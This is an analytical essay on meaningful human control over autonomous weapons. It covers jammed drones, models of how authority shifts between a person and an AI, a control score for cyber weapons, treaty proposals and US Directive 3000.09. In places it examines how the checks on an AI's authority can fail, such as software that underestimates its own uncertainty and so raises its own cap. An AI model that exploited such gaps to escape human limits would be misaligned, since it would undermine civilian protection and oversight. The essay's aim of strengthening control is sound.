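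Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, would allow only limited autonomous responses when communications fail, under strict conditions programmed in advance. That is sensible but too general, because an army could describe either of the last two policies in those words. Bell's history of submarine warfare is a reason to be more exact. The old rules required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and see to its crew's safety before sinking it, which left a submarine exposed on the surface. Germany abandoned these rules in 1915, as the United States did against Japan in the Second World War. Armies would face similar pressure to abandon a rule that every jammed drone must abort, since the enemy could defeat the drone by switching on a jammer.

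Armies might follow a rule that let a drone continue its attack after losing the link, but only against the object a pilot had marked and for no more than about 15 seconds. At 25 metres a second, the drone would travel 375 metres in that time, enough to cross the jammed area around a vehicle. If the software lost track of the object or the time ran out, the drone would turn away and disarm. The ban on choosing another target would be a fixed limit. The army would set the 15 seconds beforehand as a compromise, and could reasonably choose a shorter time near houses.

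Attacks on people on foot need a stricter rule than attacks on vehicles, because a person can surrender. A drone attacking someone on foot should abort if it loses its radio link. The military disadvantage should be smaller than it would be for attacks on vehicles, because portable jammers mostly protect valuable equipment, although long-range jamming would still let some soldiers escape.

Some lorries would also escape, including the one that takes 30 seconds to catch, if the link failed early in the chase. If these restrictions cut the hit rate from 75 to 60 per cent, a unit would need 1.7 drones per hit instead of 1.3, still far fewer than the 5 to 10 it needs when pilots steer by hand.

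## Simulating how authority shifts during a mission

A rule for a jammed drone only has to cover one handover, at a moment its designers can foresee. When a person and a machine work together for longer, the best division of labour can change many times, because the person tires, the situation becomes clearer or the software starts to make mistakes. Some researchers have begun to describe these changes mathematically. Their formulas specify whether a good value on one measure can make up for a bad value on another, which written policies often leave vague.

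### An hour in a planning cell

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a person and an AI system judging, before any weapon is launched, whether a hypothetical attack would be proportionate. In the scenario, an air force wants to send crewed aircraft against a coastal city's air defences. A cyber operation would first use an unknown software flaw to disable the defences' command servers for 60 minutes. The city's military and civilian services share infrastructure, so the cyber operation could also cut hospitals' data links and disrupt shipping control.

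The AI estimates the possible outcomes of different choices and assigns a confidence level to each. The operator marks the civilian systems that the attack could affect. The simulation tracks six quantities during an hour of planning. Most start between 0 and 1, and each rises or falls at a rate that depends on the others or on outside conditions.

| Quantity | What it measures | Start | Raised by | Lowered by |
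|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expertise | The operator's knowledge of this mission | 0.50 | Feedback from the AI | Workload |
| AI competence | The AI's accuracy in this setting | 0.40 | Feedback from the operator | Uncertainty in the surroundings |
| Shared awareness | How closely the two agree about the situation | 0.25 | Exchanging updates and intentions | Gaps in what each can observe |
| Trust | The operator's trust in the AI | 0.40 | The AI outperforming the operator | A term for explanations |
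| AI authority | How much the operator delegates | 0.20 | Trust and shared awareness | Uncertainty |
| Workload | The operator's mental load | 0.30 | The pace of incoming tasks | A term for work still done by hand |

Authority is the most important quantity for shared control and also the most vaguely defined. Maathuis and Cools do not specify what an AI with an authority of 0.20 may do that one with 0.10 may not. Before a real headquarters could use the number, someone would have to translate it into permissions. For example, an AI might be allowed to draft the harm estimate at 0.2 and to submit it without review at 0.6.

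### Why uncertainty hardly slows the machine

The equation for authority is

rate of change of authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, uncertainty is 0.35, so the rate is

0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = +0.18

The terms for awareness and uncertainty happen to cancel, so trust alone sets the initial rate, and the AI gains authority.

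Maathuis and Cools describe this as a strict policy under which authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes, but their weights do not produce that result. If uncertainty jumped to 1 at the start, authority would change at a rate of 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.25 = 0.0175, so it would still rise, only more slowly. Authority would fall only if uncertainty exceeded 1.07. To stop the rise at an uncertainty of 0.7, the weight on uncertainty would have to be about 0.38 instead of 0.25.

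The problem gets worse as trust and awareness increase. With trust at 0.8 and awareness at 0.6, authority rises at +0.32 even when uncertainty is 1. The operator may have formed that trust in calm conditions that no longer hold. The model also treats any increase in trust as a reason to delegate, although Maathuis and Cools call the quantity "trust calibration", which should mean matching trust to the AI's reliability. Under this equation, the officers who stopped checking Lavender's lists after one encouraging sample would have been right to delegate more to it.

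### The collapse of trust

For the first half-hour of the simulation, the operator and the AI learn from each other, their views of the situation converge, and authority rises slowly. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight rules can scale back the AI's role, and authority drops sharply. The calculated military advantage falls below zero while the expected harm stays high. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour (about 26 minutes). Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners would have to delay, abandon or rework the attack.

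They blame the collapse on uncertainty, but uncertainty does not appear in the equation for trust and can affect trust only by reducing the AI's competence. Uncertainty had also been 0.35 since the first minute, so a change in it could not have caused trust to drop suddenly halfway through the hour.

Another possible explanation for the collapse is a misplaced minus sign in the equation, in which case the collapse would not be evidence of how teams behave. Trust rises with the AI's performance relative to the operator's and falls with a term labelled EQ, which probably stands for explanation quality. If it does, the sign is wrong, because better explanations would reduce trust. The AI also starts out less competent than the operator, so both terms would push trust down from the beginning. If EQ instead measures how poor the explanations are, the sign is right.

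Even a complete loss of trust would not explain the sharp drop in authority. With awareness and uncertainty at their starting values, zero trust makes authority's rate of change exactly zero, so authority would stop rising but would not fall. Awareness had improved by the middle of the hour, which should have kept authority rising. Authority could have fallen only if trust went below zero, awareness dropped below its starting value, or the simulation included a rule that the paper describes only in words, such as the one that cuts authority when the operator's workload passes a safety threshold.

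The workload equation has a similar problem. It is

rate of change of workload = *θ*₁ × task rate − *θ*₂ × (1 − authority)

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are positive weights. Maathuis and Cools describe 1 − authority as the share of the work that the operator still does by hand, and the whole term as the relief that automation brings. But the more work the operator does by hand, the more the equation reduces the workload. At an authority of 0.2 it subtracts 0.8 × *θ*₂, and at 0.9 only 0.1 × *θ*₂, so delegating makes the operator busier. That could be realistic if supervising the AI were harder than doing the work, and the paper does mention such an effect elsewhere, but it is the opposite of the relief that this term is supposed to represent.

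### What the 44 per cent is worth

Readers cannot check the 44 per cent from the paper, because Maathuis and Cools give no formulas for military advantage or civilian harm. The model reproduces expected behaviour, such as withdrawing autonomy under uncertainty, because they built that behaviour into it. They count this as a success, but it is not independent evidence that the model is sound. They also do not compare the results with those of any real planning team. The data for this would be hard to get. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, which presents an earlier model in the same field, explains that armed forces keep cyber operations secret and few datasets exist.

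The simulation favours delegation by assuming that military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. Restricting the AI therefore makes the attack look less valuable, even though disabling the command servers would help the aircraft equally whether a person or a machine had assessed the operation. Slower planning could make the air force miss an opportunity, but the model could represent the effect of delay separately.

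The share of the hour with a positive score is also not a legal test, because a commander decides at a particular time, on the information then available. An attack that was proportionate at minute 10 may not be at minute 50, and the simulation is more useful as a reminder of this than as a measurement. Maathuis (2026) notes that existing models often treat proportionality as a single yes-or-no decision, when the judgement changes with events. This is a reason to repeat the assessment shortly before launch and to record which facts would change it.

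Another of her models, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, starts from rule tables that combine civilian deaths, injuries, damage to objects and military advantage. A lawyer would find such tables easier to examine than a score without a formula, because the lawyer could see which combinations of deaths and advantage the designer treated as acceptable.

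### When taking over is worth the cost

In the planning simulation, authority gradually rises and falls. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, instead assume that either the person or the machine is fully in control at any moment, and ask when a switch is worthwhile. Their model is for general robotics, not weapons. The person and the machine share the aim of minimising a combined measure of poor performance, effort and the trouble of switching over the whole task.

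If the machine is in control, there are three sensible options. The team can leave things as they are. The person can override the machine, which costs *h* and succeeds with probability *p*. Or the machine can ask to hand over and the person can accept, which costs *h* + *a* but always succeeds. Let *Δ* be how much more the rest of the task would cost under the machine than under the person. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the expected change in cost is

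- for an override: *h* − *pΔ*
- for an agreed handover: *h* + *a* − *Δ*

A negative number means an improvement, so the best choice is the one with the lowest number. An override becomes worthwhile when *Δ* exceeds *h*/*p*, and an agreed handover becomes better than an override when *Δ* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*).

Using Banik and Hovakimyan's values of *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, we can compare an attentive operator, whose overrides take effect 70 per cent of the time, with an inattentive one, whose overrides take effect 30 per cent of the time.

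| Extra cost of leaving the machine in control (*Δ*) | Attentive operator (*p* = 0.7) | Inattentive operator (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Machine keeps control | Machine keeps control |
| 0.45 | Person overrides | Machine keeps control |
| 0.60 | Person overrides | Agreed handover |
| 0.80 | Agreed handover | Agreed handover |

The attentive operator should step in once the machine's disadvantage passes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. For the inattentive operator, overriding is never the best choice, because an agreed handover is better whenever switching is worthwhile. Overriding can be best only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which here is 0.6.

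The published rule is wrong when the operator is inattentive. It calls for a handover as soon as *Δ* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), about 0.29 in this example, because the derivation omits the comparison between a handover and doing nothing. At *Δ* = 0.4, the handover would avoid a loss of 0.4 but add one of 0.5. The correct threshold is *h* + *a*, or 0.5.

Overriding may never be worthwhile even when *p* reaches its critical value. In a companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), the critical value was 0.636, but overrides became worthwhile only at about 0.68. When *p* was 0.9, they were the best choice in 32 of 40 steps. The critical value is also a poor standard for supervision, because a designer can lower it by increasing the penalty for agreed handovers. Raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers it from 0.6 to 0.33 without making the operator any more attentive.

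### A machine that does not know it is wrong

An agreed handover requires the machine to detect that the person would do better. That is plausible for a robot that can measure how far it has strayed from its course, but less so for a weapon that has misidentified its target. When the Patriot software classified a Tornado as a missile, nothing triggered a request for help. Without a handover option, the attentive operator's threshold stays at 0.43, but the inattentive operator's rises to 0.3/0.3, or 1.0. In the model, the machine's mistake therefore has to be more than twice as serious to justify intervention by an inattentive operator as by an attentive one.

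This follows from the assumptions, but it would be a bad policy for a weapon. If the supervisor is tired, the model leaves the machine in control for longer, because an attempt to intervene will probably fail. An army should instead not let the weapon operate at L4 with that supervisor. Banik and Hovakimyan sensibly recommend alerting the operator or making it easier to take over when *p* is too low, but the model doesn't require the machine to wait until somebody has done so.

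The right remedy also depends on the meaning of *p*, which the two papers define differently. In the companion paper, *p* is the chance that an attempted override works. It may be low because the interface is slow, and a better switch would help. In the other paper, *p* is the operator's inclination to intervene, which depends on trust and fatigue, so raising it calls for training, rest or fewer systems to watch. An army cannot tell from a single estimate of *p* which of these remedies it needs.

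The evidence that optimal switching helps comes from simulations in which the operators are also simulated. In one, a small drone descends to a set height. The switching policy had an average penalty of 40.5 units, which is 6 per cent lower than with the person always in control (43.2) and 11 per cent lower than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 per cent, which its own results contradict. The task lasts three seconds, during which control changes hands about 1.8 times. A real person could hardly work out what was happening in that time, let alone take control and hand it back.

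In the companion paper's simulation of a car keeping to its lane, switching control between the person and the machine reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65 per cent compared with the machine alone. Keeping the person in control throughout reduced it by 17.64 per cent, so most of the benefit came from the simulated person's better steering, and choosing when to switch added only about one percentage point.

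A simpler policy performed worst in the drone simulation. It gave control to the person whenever the drone was too far off target and returned it to the machine when the error shrank. Its penalty was 55.3 units, higher than for never switching. The result depends on how the penalties were set, but it is a reason to be wary of policies that pass control to a person whenever a single reading crosses a threshold. Armies would have a similar problem with a weapon that returned control to its supervisor whenever its confidence briefly dropped.

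Both papers assume that the person and the machine want the same thing. The earlier *Flip Co-op* (2025) also covers partners whose goals differ somewhat, which is closer to the situation of an officer who cares more about civilians than the software's designers did.

A person and a machine can also share control continuously instead of passing it back and forth. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) simulated robots that add their own effort to a person's and continually adjust it to how the person seems to be behaving. In one test, their method cut the accumulated cost by 40 per cent compared with a robot that assumed the most likely behaviour, though the simulated person worked slightly harder. A drone pilot does something similar when nudging an aircraft that is already tracking a lorry. Blending control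 in this way suits steering but not the decision to fire, which is a yes or a no. It would also make responsibility harder to establish, because there would be no moment of handover to record.

### A score for control of cyber weapons

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, approach the question from the other end. Instead of modelling changes in control, they score how much control a state has over a cyber weapon that selects its own targets. Five components, each between 0 and 1, make up the score:

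score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The understanding and prediction components concern what the state knows about the weapon before using it. The override component measures whether an operator can abort the operation, the time component measures how long the operator has before the damage becomes irreversible, and the audit component measures whether an outside body can review what the weapon did. The score rates the available means of control, whereas the ResQu measure estimates how much a reviewer affects the outcome.

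The pass mark depends on the targets. If *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, the pass mark is

0.7*π* + 0.28

It is 0.875 when *π* is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The 0.28 comes from assuming that an attack's military advantage should be at least 15 times the harm. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted this figure and that the weights are illustrative. The ratio also requires a common unit for advantage and harm, which the law does not provide.

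Under a plain weighted sum, a weapon that nobody can stop could still score 0.70 if it were perfect in every other respect. That score reaches the pass mark whenever *π* is 0.60 or less, which includes targets that are more likely civilian than not. Good records and careful study beforehand could therefore make up for having no way to abort.

Nayak and colleagues notice this problem and set a minimum score for each component. Override must score at least about 0.93, and each of the others at least *π*. The weapon that nobody can stop then fails, whatever its total. A weapon whose operator depends on a link that may be unavailable would also fail, because the scoring guide gives such a link only 0.5. Applied to weapons in general, these minimums would exclude most drones that an enemy can jam.

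However, the proposed treaty text leaves out the check and uses only the total score. A state would be responsible for the harm its weapon causes unless it could show that the weapon's total score exceeded the pass mark and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. A state could therefore use this defence for a weapon without an override if the weapon scored well enough on everything else and then malfunctioned, which is when an override would have mattered most.

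Eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states scored between 0.19 and 0.66. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, scored 0.44. Volt Typhoon, a long-running Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure, had the highest score. All eleven also failed every separate check, so this result does not depend on the weights.

The evidence that any weapon could pass is much weaker. A hypothetical defensive system, designed to do well, scored 0.91, but three separate runs of a large language model using the same guide scored it only 0.80 to 0.82, which fails at *π* = 0.85. Nayak and colleagues accept that it remains open whether any usable system would pass. They also point out that cyber defences often deliberately lack an override because a person would slow them down, which is the same argument navies make for automatic guns.

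### Letting limits come before weights

To test whether a formula contains a limit, one can set the most worrying factor to its worst value and everything else to its best. The authority equation has no limit. Full trust, full awareness and maximum uncertainty give 0.45 + 0.35 − 0.25, or +0.55, so the AI gains authority three times as fast as at the start, even though nobody knows what the attack would do to the hospitals. The switching model has no limit either. If someone included civilian harm in *Δ*, the model would allow the harm to continue until it outweighed the disruption to the operator.

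The control score passes this test for the power to override, because that power is checked separately. It does worse on distinction, because a perfect system would pass even if the target were certainly civilian. The pass mark in that case is 0.98, which no system in the study reached, but a perfect system would score 1 and pass every component check. Nayak and colleagues say that passing does not prove an operation lawful, so they do not claim that perfect control would justify attacking a hospital. Still, a true limit would rule out the attack before anyone calculated a score.

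Adding a limit to the authority equation would be simple. For example, a policy could let authority change as the equation describes but never exceed 1 minus uncertainty. The following example applies this limit to the values from the start of the planning hour, with authority at 0.20.

| Uncertainty | Rate of change from the weights | Maximum authority | Effect of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
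| 0.35 | +0.18 | 0.65 | Authority may rise to 0.65 |
| 0.70 | +0.09 | 0.30 | Authority may rise to 0.30 |
| 1.00 | +0.02 | 0 | Authority falls to zero at once |

Someone still has to choose the maximum, and would reasonably consider military needs. But they choose it before the mission, so an operator who has come to trust the software cannot raise it midway. The policy would also need a reliable estimate of uncertainty. If the AI supplied that estimate itself, software that underestimated its uncertainty would raise its own maximum.

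Withdrawing authority from the machine abruptly is also risky, because the work returns to a person who may be overloaded or may have lost track of events. Those in the planning cell can postpone the attack while they catch up, but a ship's crew under missile attack cannot. The crew needs limits on when the automatic mode may be switched on, because once the missile is on the radar it is too late to take authority back.

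## Strict control by default, with agreed exceptions

An army that writes its own limits on automatic fire can loosen them when they become inconvenient. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue that states should set the limits together. Under their proposal, a person would choose every target (L1 or L2) unless states had agreed to less human control for a particular kind of weapon and use.

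### Three roles for the person

The proposal starts from three objections to autonomous weapons: they may harm civilians unlawfully, leave nobody to punish for a war crime, and violate the dignity of the people they kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini use each objection to derive a role that a person must fill.

As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. This role makes sense even if the machine is usually the better judge, because the machine can make mistakes that no person would. Researchers have deliberately made image-recognition software classify a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle.

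Suppose software wrongly marks 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, and a person working alone wrongly marks 40. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly mark only 0.8 vehicles in 1,000 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.04). Requiring both to agree before an attack therefore removes 96 per cent of the software's errors, even though the person is less accurate. The gain is much smaller if the person trusts the software or relies on the same outdated database. Requiring agreement also lets more real targets escape, because either the person or the software can block an attack.

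An "accountability attractor" is someone a court could justly convict if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime. An operator who had no practical chance to use a veto does not qualify, because convicting them would be unjust. Some lawyers would instead make the state pay for all civilian damage, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace punishment, because it repairs a loss without condemning anyone's conduct.

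The role of "moral agency enactor" ensures that a human decides whether somebody dies. The philosopher Susanne Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a machine killing an enemy soldier, just as a lion is not inconsiderate when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces the decision to kill to checking that the target is legitimate. After making that check, a soldier can still consider whether to go ahead, a step that is missing when software only runs the check.

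### Matching the level to the mission

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) reject policies that fix one level of control for every weapon. Control at the planning stage alone, as in the Dutch "wider loop", leaves nobody to react when civilians enter the area. A ban on all target selection by machines would outlaw the guns that protect ships from missiles. Human supervision with a veto suits those guns, but if it were the only requirement for every weapon, armies could build offensive weapons that act too fast for the supervisor to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject L3, in which a person approves or rejects targets the machine has chosen, as a general policy because people in that role are prone to automation bias.

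Their alternative is a set of "bridge rules" that connect the three roles to particular weapons. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the required level of human control.

| | What the rule considers | Points to looser control | Points to stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mission is | Defence or attack, planned or unplanned targets, people or objects | Defence against incoming rockets | Attacks on people or crewed vehicles found during the mission |
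| Where it happens | How predictable the surroundings are, and who else is there | Open sea | A town |
| How the weapon works | How well people can predict and control it | A few fixed responses | Loitering, learned decisions, swarming |

One example rule is roughly that if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, people must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4).

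States would have to agree on each exception, and the default would cover everything else. A new weapon would therefore start at L1 or L2, and its owner would have to persuade other states to allow less control. The ICRC's rival proposal has no such default. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest where states might make exceptions.

| Level | Where states might allow it | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
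| L1 or L2 | Everywhere, as the default | Chooses each target |
| L3 | Planned attacks on known targets, and places without civilians, such as the high seas | Confirms that nothing has changed and that nobody has surrendered |
| L4 | Defence against objects only | Watches and can stop the weapon |
| L5 | Nowhere, unless limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target is still clearly a person's | Sets the limits beforehand |

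The exception for planned attacks is the weakest. Its rationale is that people have already chosen the target, so the operator only needs to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. In Minab, the targeting database had not been updated, although the site had changed years before the strike. An operator who checked the same database would have confirmed the attack, so the exception should require fresh information from an independent source. The rationale also fails if software drew up the target list, as in the officers' account of Lavender, because people then only approve the machine's choices, both during planning and before the attack.

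Human approval is a weak safeguard if the operator cannot tell why the machine picked a target. In a 2019 version of the proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini required weapons to present their data in terms people understand and to explain their recommendations. They acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and concluded that weapons without these abilities are incompatible with meaningful human control. Applied strictly, this requirement would exclude many weapons that rely on such networks, even at L3.

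They made some allowance for missile defence, where nobody has time to read an explanation. They suggested that colours could show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol for a missile, and a colour that signalled doubt might have made them wait.

### A ship, a town and a desert

A ship's gun firing at an incoming missile fits the L4 exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that full human control over every shot would be a serious security risk, and therefore problematic on humanitarian as well as military grounds. They would also accept L4 for systems that shoot down rockets fired at a vehicle, but not where many civilians are present.

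In Iraq in 2003, limiting targets to objects would not have stopped the Patriot from firing on aircraft that its software had misclassified, but requiring structured surroundings might have. The airspace was hardly structured because there were so many friendly flights, so the requirement could have confined automatic fire to areas or times without friendly aircraft.

A drone hunting vehicles in a town meets almost none of the conditions for looser control. It attacks, and it searches for targets nobody identified in advance. The vehicles have people in them, and civilians are all around. So the default applies, and a person must choose each vehicle. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has marked a vehicle, the drone is still allowed to hit it, because Amoroso and Tamburrini count a munition locked on to a target chosen by a person as L1.

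The proposal has a gap because the level depends on who chose the target, not on whether anyone can still call off the attack. A drone that follows a van through a town for 80 seconds without a link stays at L1, although nobody is acting as a fail-safe. States could close most of this gap by limiting attacks that nobody can stop to a few seconds.

A radar-seeking munition such as the Harpy NG, searching a desert for nine hours, is harder to classify. The absence of civilians points to L3, but the long search points to L1 or L2. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote that loitering should "always be treated as a compelling factor" in favour of the stricter levels. By 2021 they had softened this, saying that loitering should favour those levels "in principle". They do not explain in either version which consideration prevails.

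By default, the munition stays at L1 or L2 until states agree otherwise. This default does not help them decide whether to agree, but they could ask how quickly the commander's knowledge of the area is likely to go out of date. L3 seems reasonable over a desert that almost nobody enters, but not over one that herders or refugees regularly cross.

Even at L3, the munition would have to hold off attacking whenever the enemy jammed the link, because a nine-hour search far exceeds the tight limits that might justify L5.

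### Where military need comes in

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that states should consider military reasons for autonomy as long as these do not jeopardise the three roles, which treats the roles as limits. A year later, they discussed missions in which a weak radio link makes L1 and L2 impracticable. There they wrote that "military considerations should be balanced against humanitarian ones", which sounds more like weighing the two than setting limits.

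The two statements are compatible if states consider military need only when choosing among levels at which a person can still fill all three roles. If L1, L2 and L3 all meet that condition for a mission, states may choose L3 because it needs less bandwidth. If only L1 and L2 meet it, no military advantage can justify L3, a limit that the equation for authority in the planning simulation lacks.

The limit is less firm than it looks, because a person can fill these roles well or badly. The proposal allows L4 for a ship's gun even though a crew with nine seconds to stop it is a poor fail-safe. The main justification is that a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone. States would therefore decide how much control is enough for a given risk, and a government that wants an exception has an incentive to argue that very little is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require each government to tell the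 others which exceptions it wants and give its ethical and legal reasons, which would at least expose weak arguments.

### If machines obeyed the law better than soldiers

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, considers being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". Soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, revenge or frustration, and neither training nor the law has stopped them. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes' attack on an Iranian airliner. Robots working beside soldiers could report violations, and their presence alone might deter some. Arkin argues that if such machines spared more civilians than soldiers do, armies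 might have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin thought machines could eventually outperform soldiers in narrow situations, but "not soon and not easily". He wanted the machines to work alongside people, and he supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards.

Most of the advantages he lists do not require removing the person. An operator can keep a remotely controlled robot waiting under fire without being in danger, better sensors can inform a person's choice, and a robot can report a war crime without being allowed to shoot. Speed is the main exception, and the proposal already allows L4 for missile defence, where speed matters most.

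His argument is stronger against the default itself. At L1, a vengeful soldier can choose to attack civilians, and nothing in Sharkey's five levels lets the machine refuse. At L3, the software and the soldier both have to accept the target. States could keep the default and add a similar safeguard, such as software that blocks fire on a marked ambulance. Arkin notes that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders, but a block that applied only to protected markings would still let commanders attack nearly every lawful target.

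The proposal would still reject some machines that harm fewer civilians than people do. An exception must preserve all three roles, so a better legal record is not enough if nobody can answer for the attack or no human decides who dies. Defenders of the proposal have to explain why preserving those roles could be worth additional civilian deaths.

### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to letting autonomous weapons decide to kill, even assuming the weapons obey the law as well as people do, or better. They argue that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would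 have fired.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their criticism on a soldier's ability to choose. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, so both the soldier and the target can believe that the outcome is still open. The two writers regard that belief as part of human dignity. Other critics object that machines lack compassion, an argument that invites the reply that they also lack cruelty.

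They also fear that autonomous weapons would use all the force the law permits against every lawful target. For example, if soldiers spare 30 of every 1,000 people they could lawfully kill, a machine that spares nobody would kill 30 more. Because those deaths would be lawful, a comparison of how often soldiers and machines break the law would not count them.

Shany and Shereshevsky give great weight to choice but accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh its loss. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead treat moral agency as a limit that such benefits cannot override. Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that a machine able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, although it would still be following a program when it showed mercy.

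Artillery is a difficult case for this argument. A crew shelling soldiers it cannot see has no chance to notice something about them that might make it hold fire, yet few people object to artillery on that ground. The crew can refuse to fire, but a commander can also refuse to launch an autonomous munition. The clearest difference is that the commander may decide hours earlier, without knowing which people the munition will find. The argument is therefore most persuasive against weapons that search for people over long periods, and it does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

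Shany and Shereshevsky's approach is too lenient towards software that recommends targets. They hold that officers who approve a recommendation keep their agency as long as they are formally able to refuse, even under strong pressure to agree. They leave aside whether the intelligence is accurate and whether anyone can verify it. By this standard, the 20-second checks in Gaza that officers described would preserve human choice. But an officer who learns only that the target is male has almost no reason to show mercy, so the target would have little reason to hope for it.

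Shany and Shereshevsky also look for a requirement of human control in existing law, because they doubt that states will soon agree on a treaty. The law of war does not mention such a requirement. They consider the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that applies "the laws of humanity" to cases that treaties do not cover, but worry that armies could respond with equally broad appeals to military necessity. They think human rights law is more promising. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, has interpreted the right to life as including a life with dignity. It has also raised concerns about weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, but did not declare them unlawful. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept their reading.

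### Rivals and reluctant states

Militaries often worry that rivals will ignore any agreement. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalls that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139. The exceptions make compliance easier, since a state could keep its automatic missile defences and its munitions that lock on to chosen targets. It would mainly give up weapons that search for targets without supervision. That loss would matter most against an enemy who is good at jamming. Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I already requires armies to protect civilians whatever the other side does.

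Amoroso and Tamburrini take up an earlier suggestion for detecting cheating, in which states record every engagement and give the record to a treaty body if there is enough evidence of an illegal autonomous attack. This would be hard to apply to small drones, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for approval, and its own records may not survive the explosion. However, the control station could record the target the pilot marked, and a state that repeatedly had no such record would look suspicious.

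Restraint may also benefit a state whose rival does not comply. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that limiting attacks to the speed of human reactions reduces the risk that two sides' weapons will provoke each other into an unintended war. This escalation requires automatic responses on both sides, so people on one side may be able to stop it.

Getting states to agree to a treaty may be harder. Amoroso and Tamburrini reported in 2020 that the talks in Geneva had stalled, mainly because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed any regulation. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that negotiable exceptions will make a treaty more acceptable. Once a treaty exists, strict control stays in place wherever states fail to agree on an exception.

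Strict control by default is an obstacle to a treaty until exceptions are agreed. No state whose navy depends on automatic guns will join a treaty that makes them unlawful unless other states, including its enemies, first agree to an exception. The treaty would therefore have to start with a list of exceptions, and Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS are obvious candidates. It would also need a procedure for adding exceptions that no single state could block.

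Without a treaty, governments could apply the bridge rules in the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Shany and Shereshevsky consider these reviews the natural place for a state to show that an autonomous weapon would improve compliance enough to justify removing the person. But each government would judge its own exceptions, and a weapon that failed one review could pass the next if the government changed its policy.

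## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Without a treaty, each government decides how far machines may choose targets. The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), governs how the armed services design, test, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions.

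The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects news reports that say it does. It adds that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, much as in the ICRC's definition. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

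Operator-supervised weapons are at L4 and other autonomous weapons at L5. The semi-autonomous class seems to cover L1 to L3, because software is allowed to find and point out possible targets as long as the operator decides which to attack. The directive therefore does not distinguish between an officer who picks a target and one who approves the software's pick, although automation bias is a much greater danger when officers only approve.

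The table applies these classes to weapons like those in earlier sections, as if American forces were acquiring them.

| Weapon and intended use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that follows a lorry its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A radar-guided missile that pilots fire only at a line of tanks they have chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same missile, if pilots may also fire it into an area to attack any tank there | Autonomous | Yes |
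| A Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
| A munition that circles for hours and attacks any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon | Outside the directive | No |
| A mine, or a cyber weapon that chooses its own targets | Outside the directive | No |

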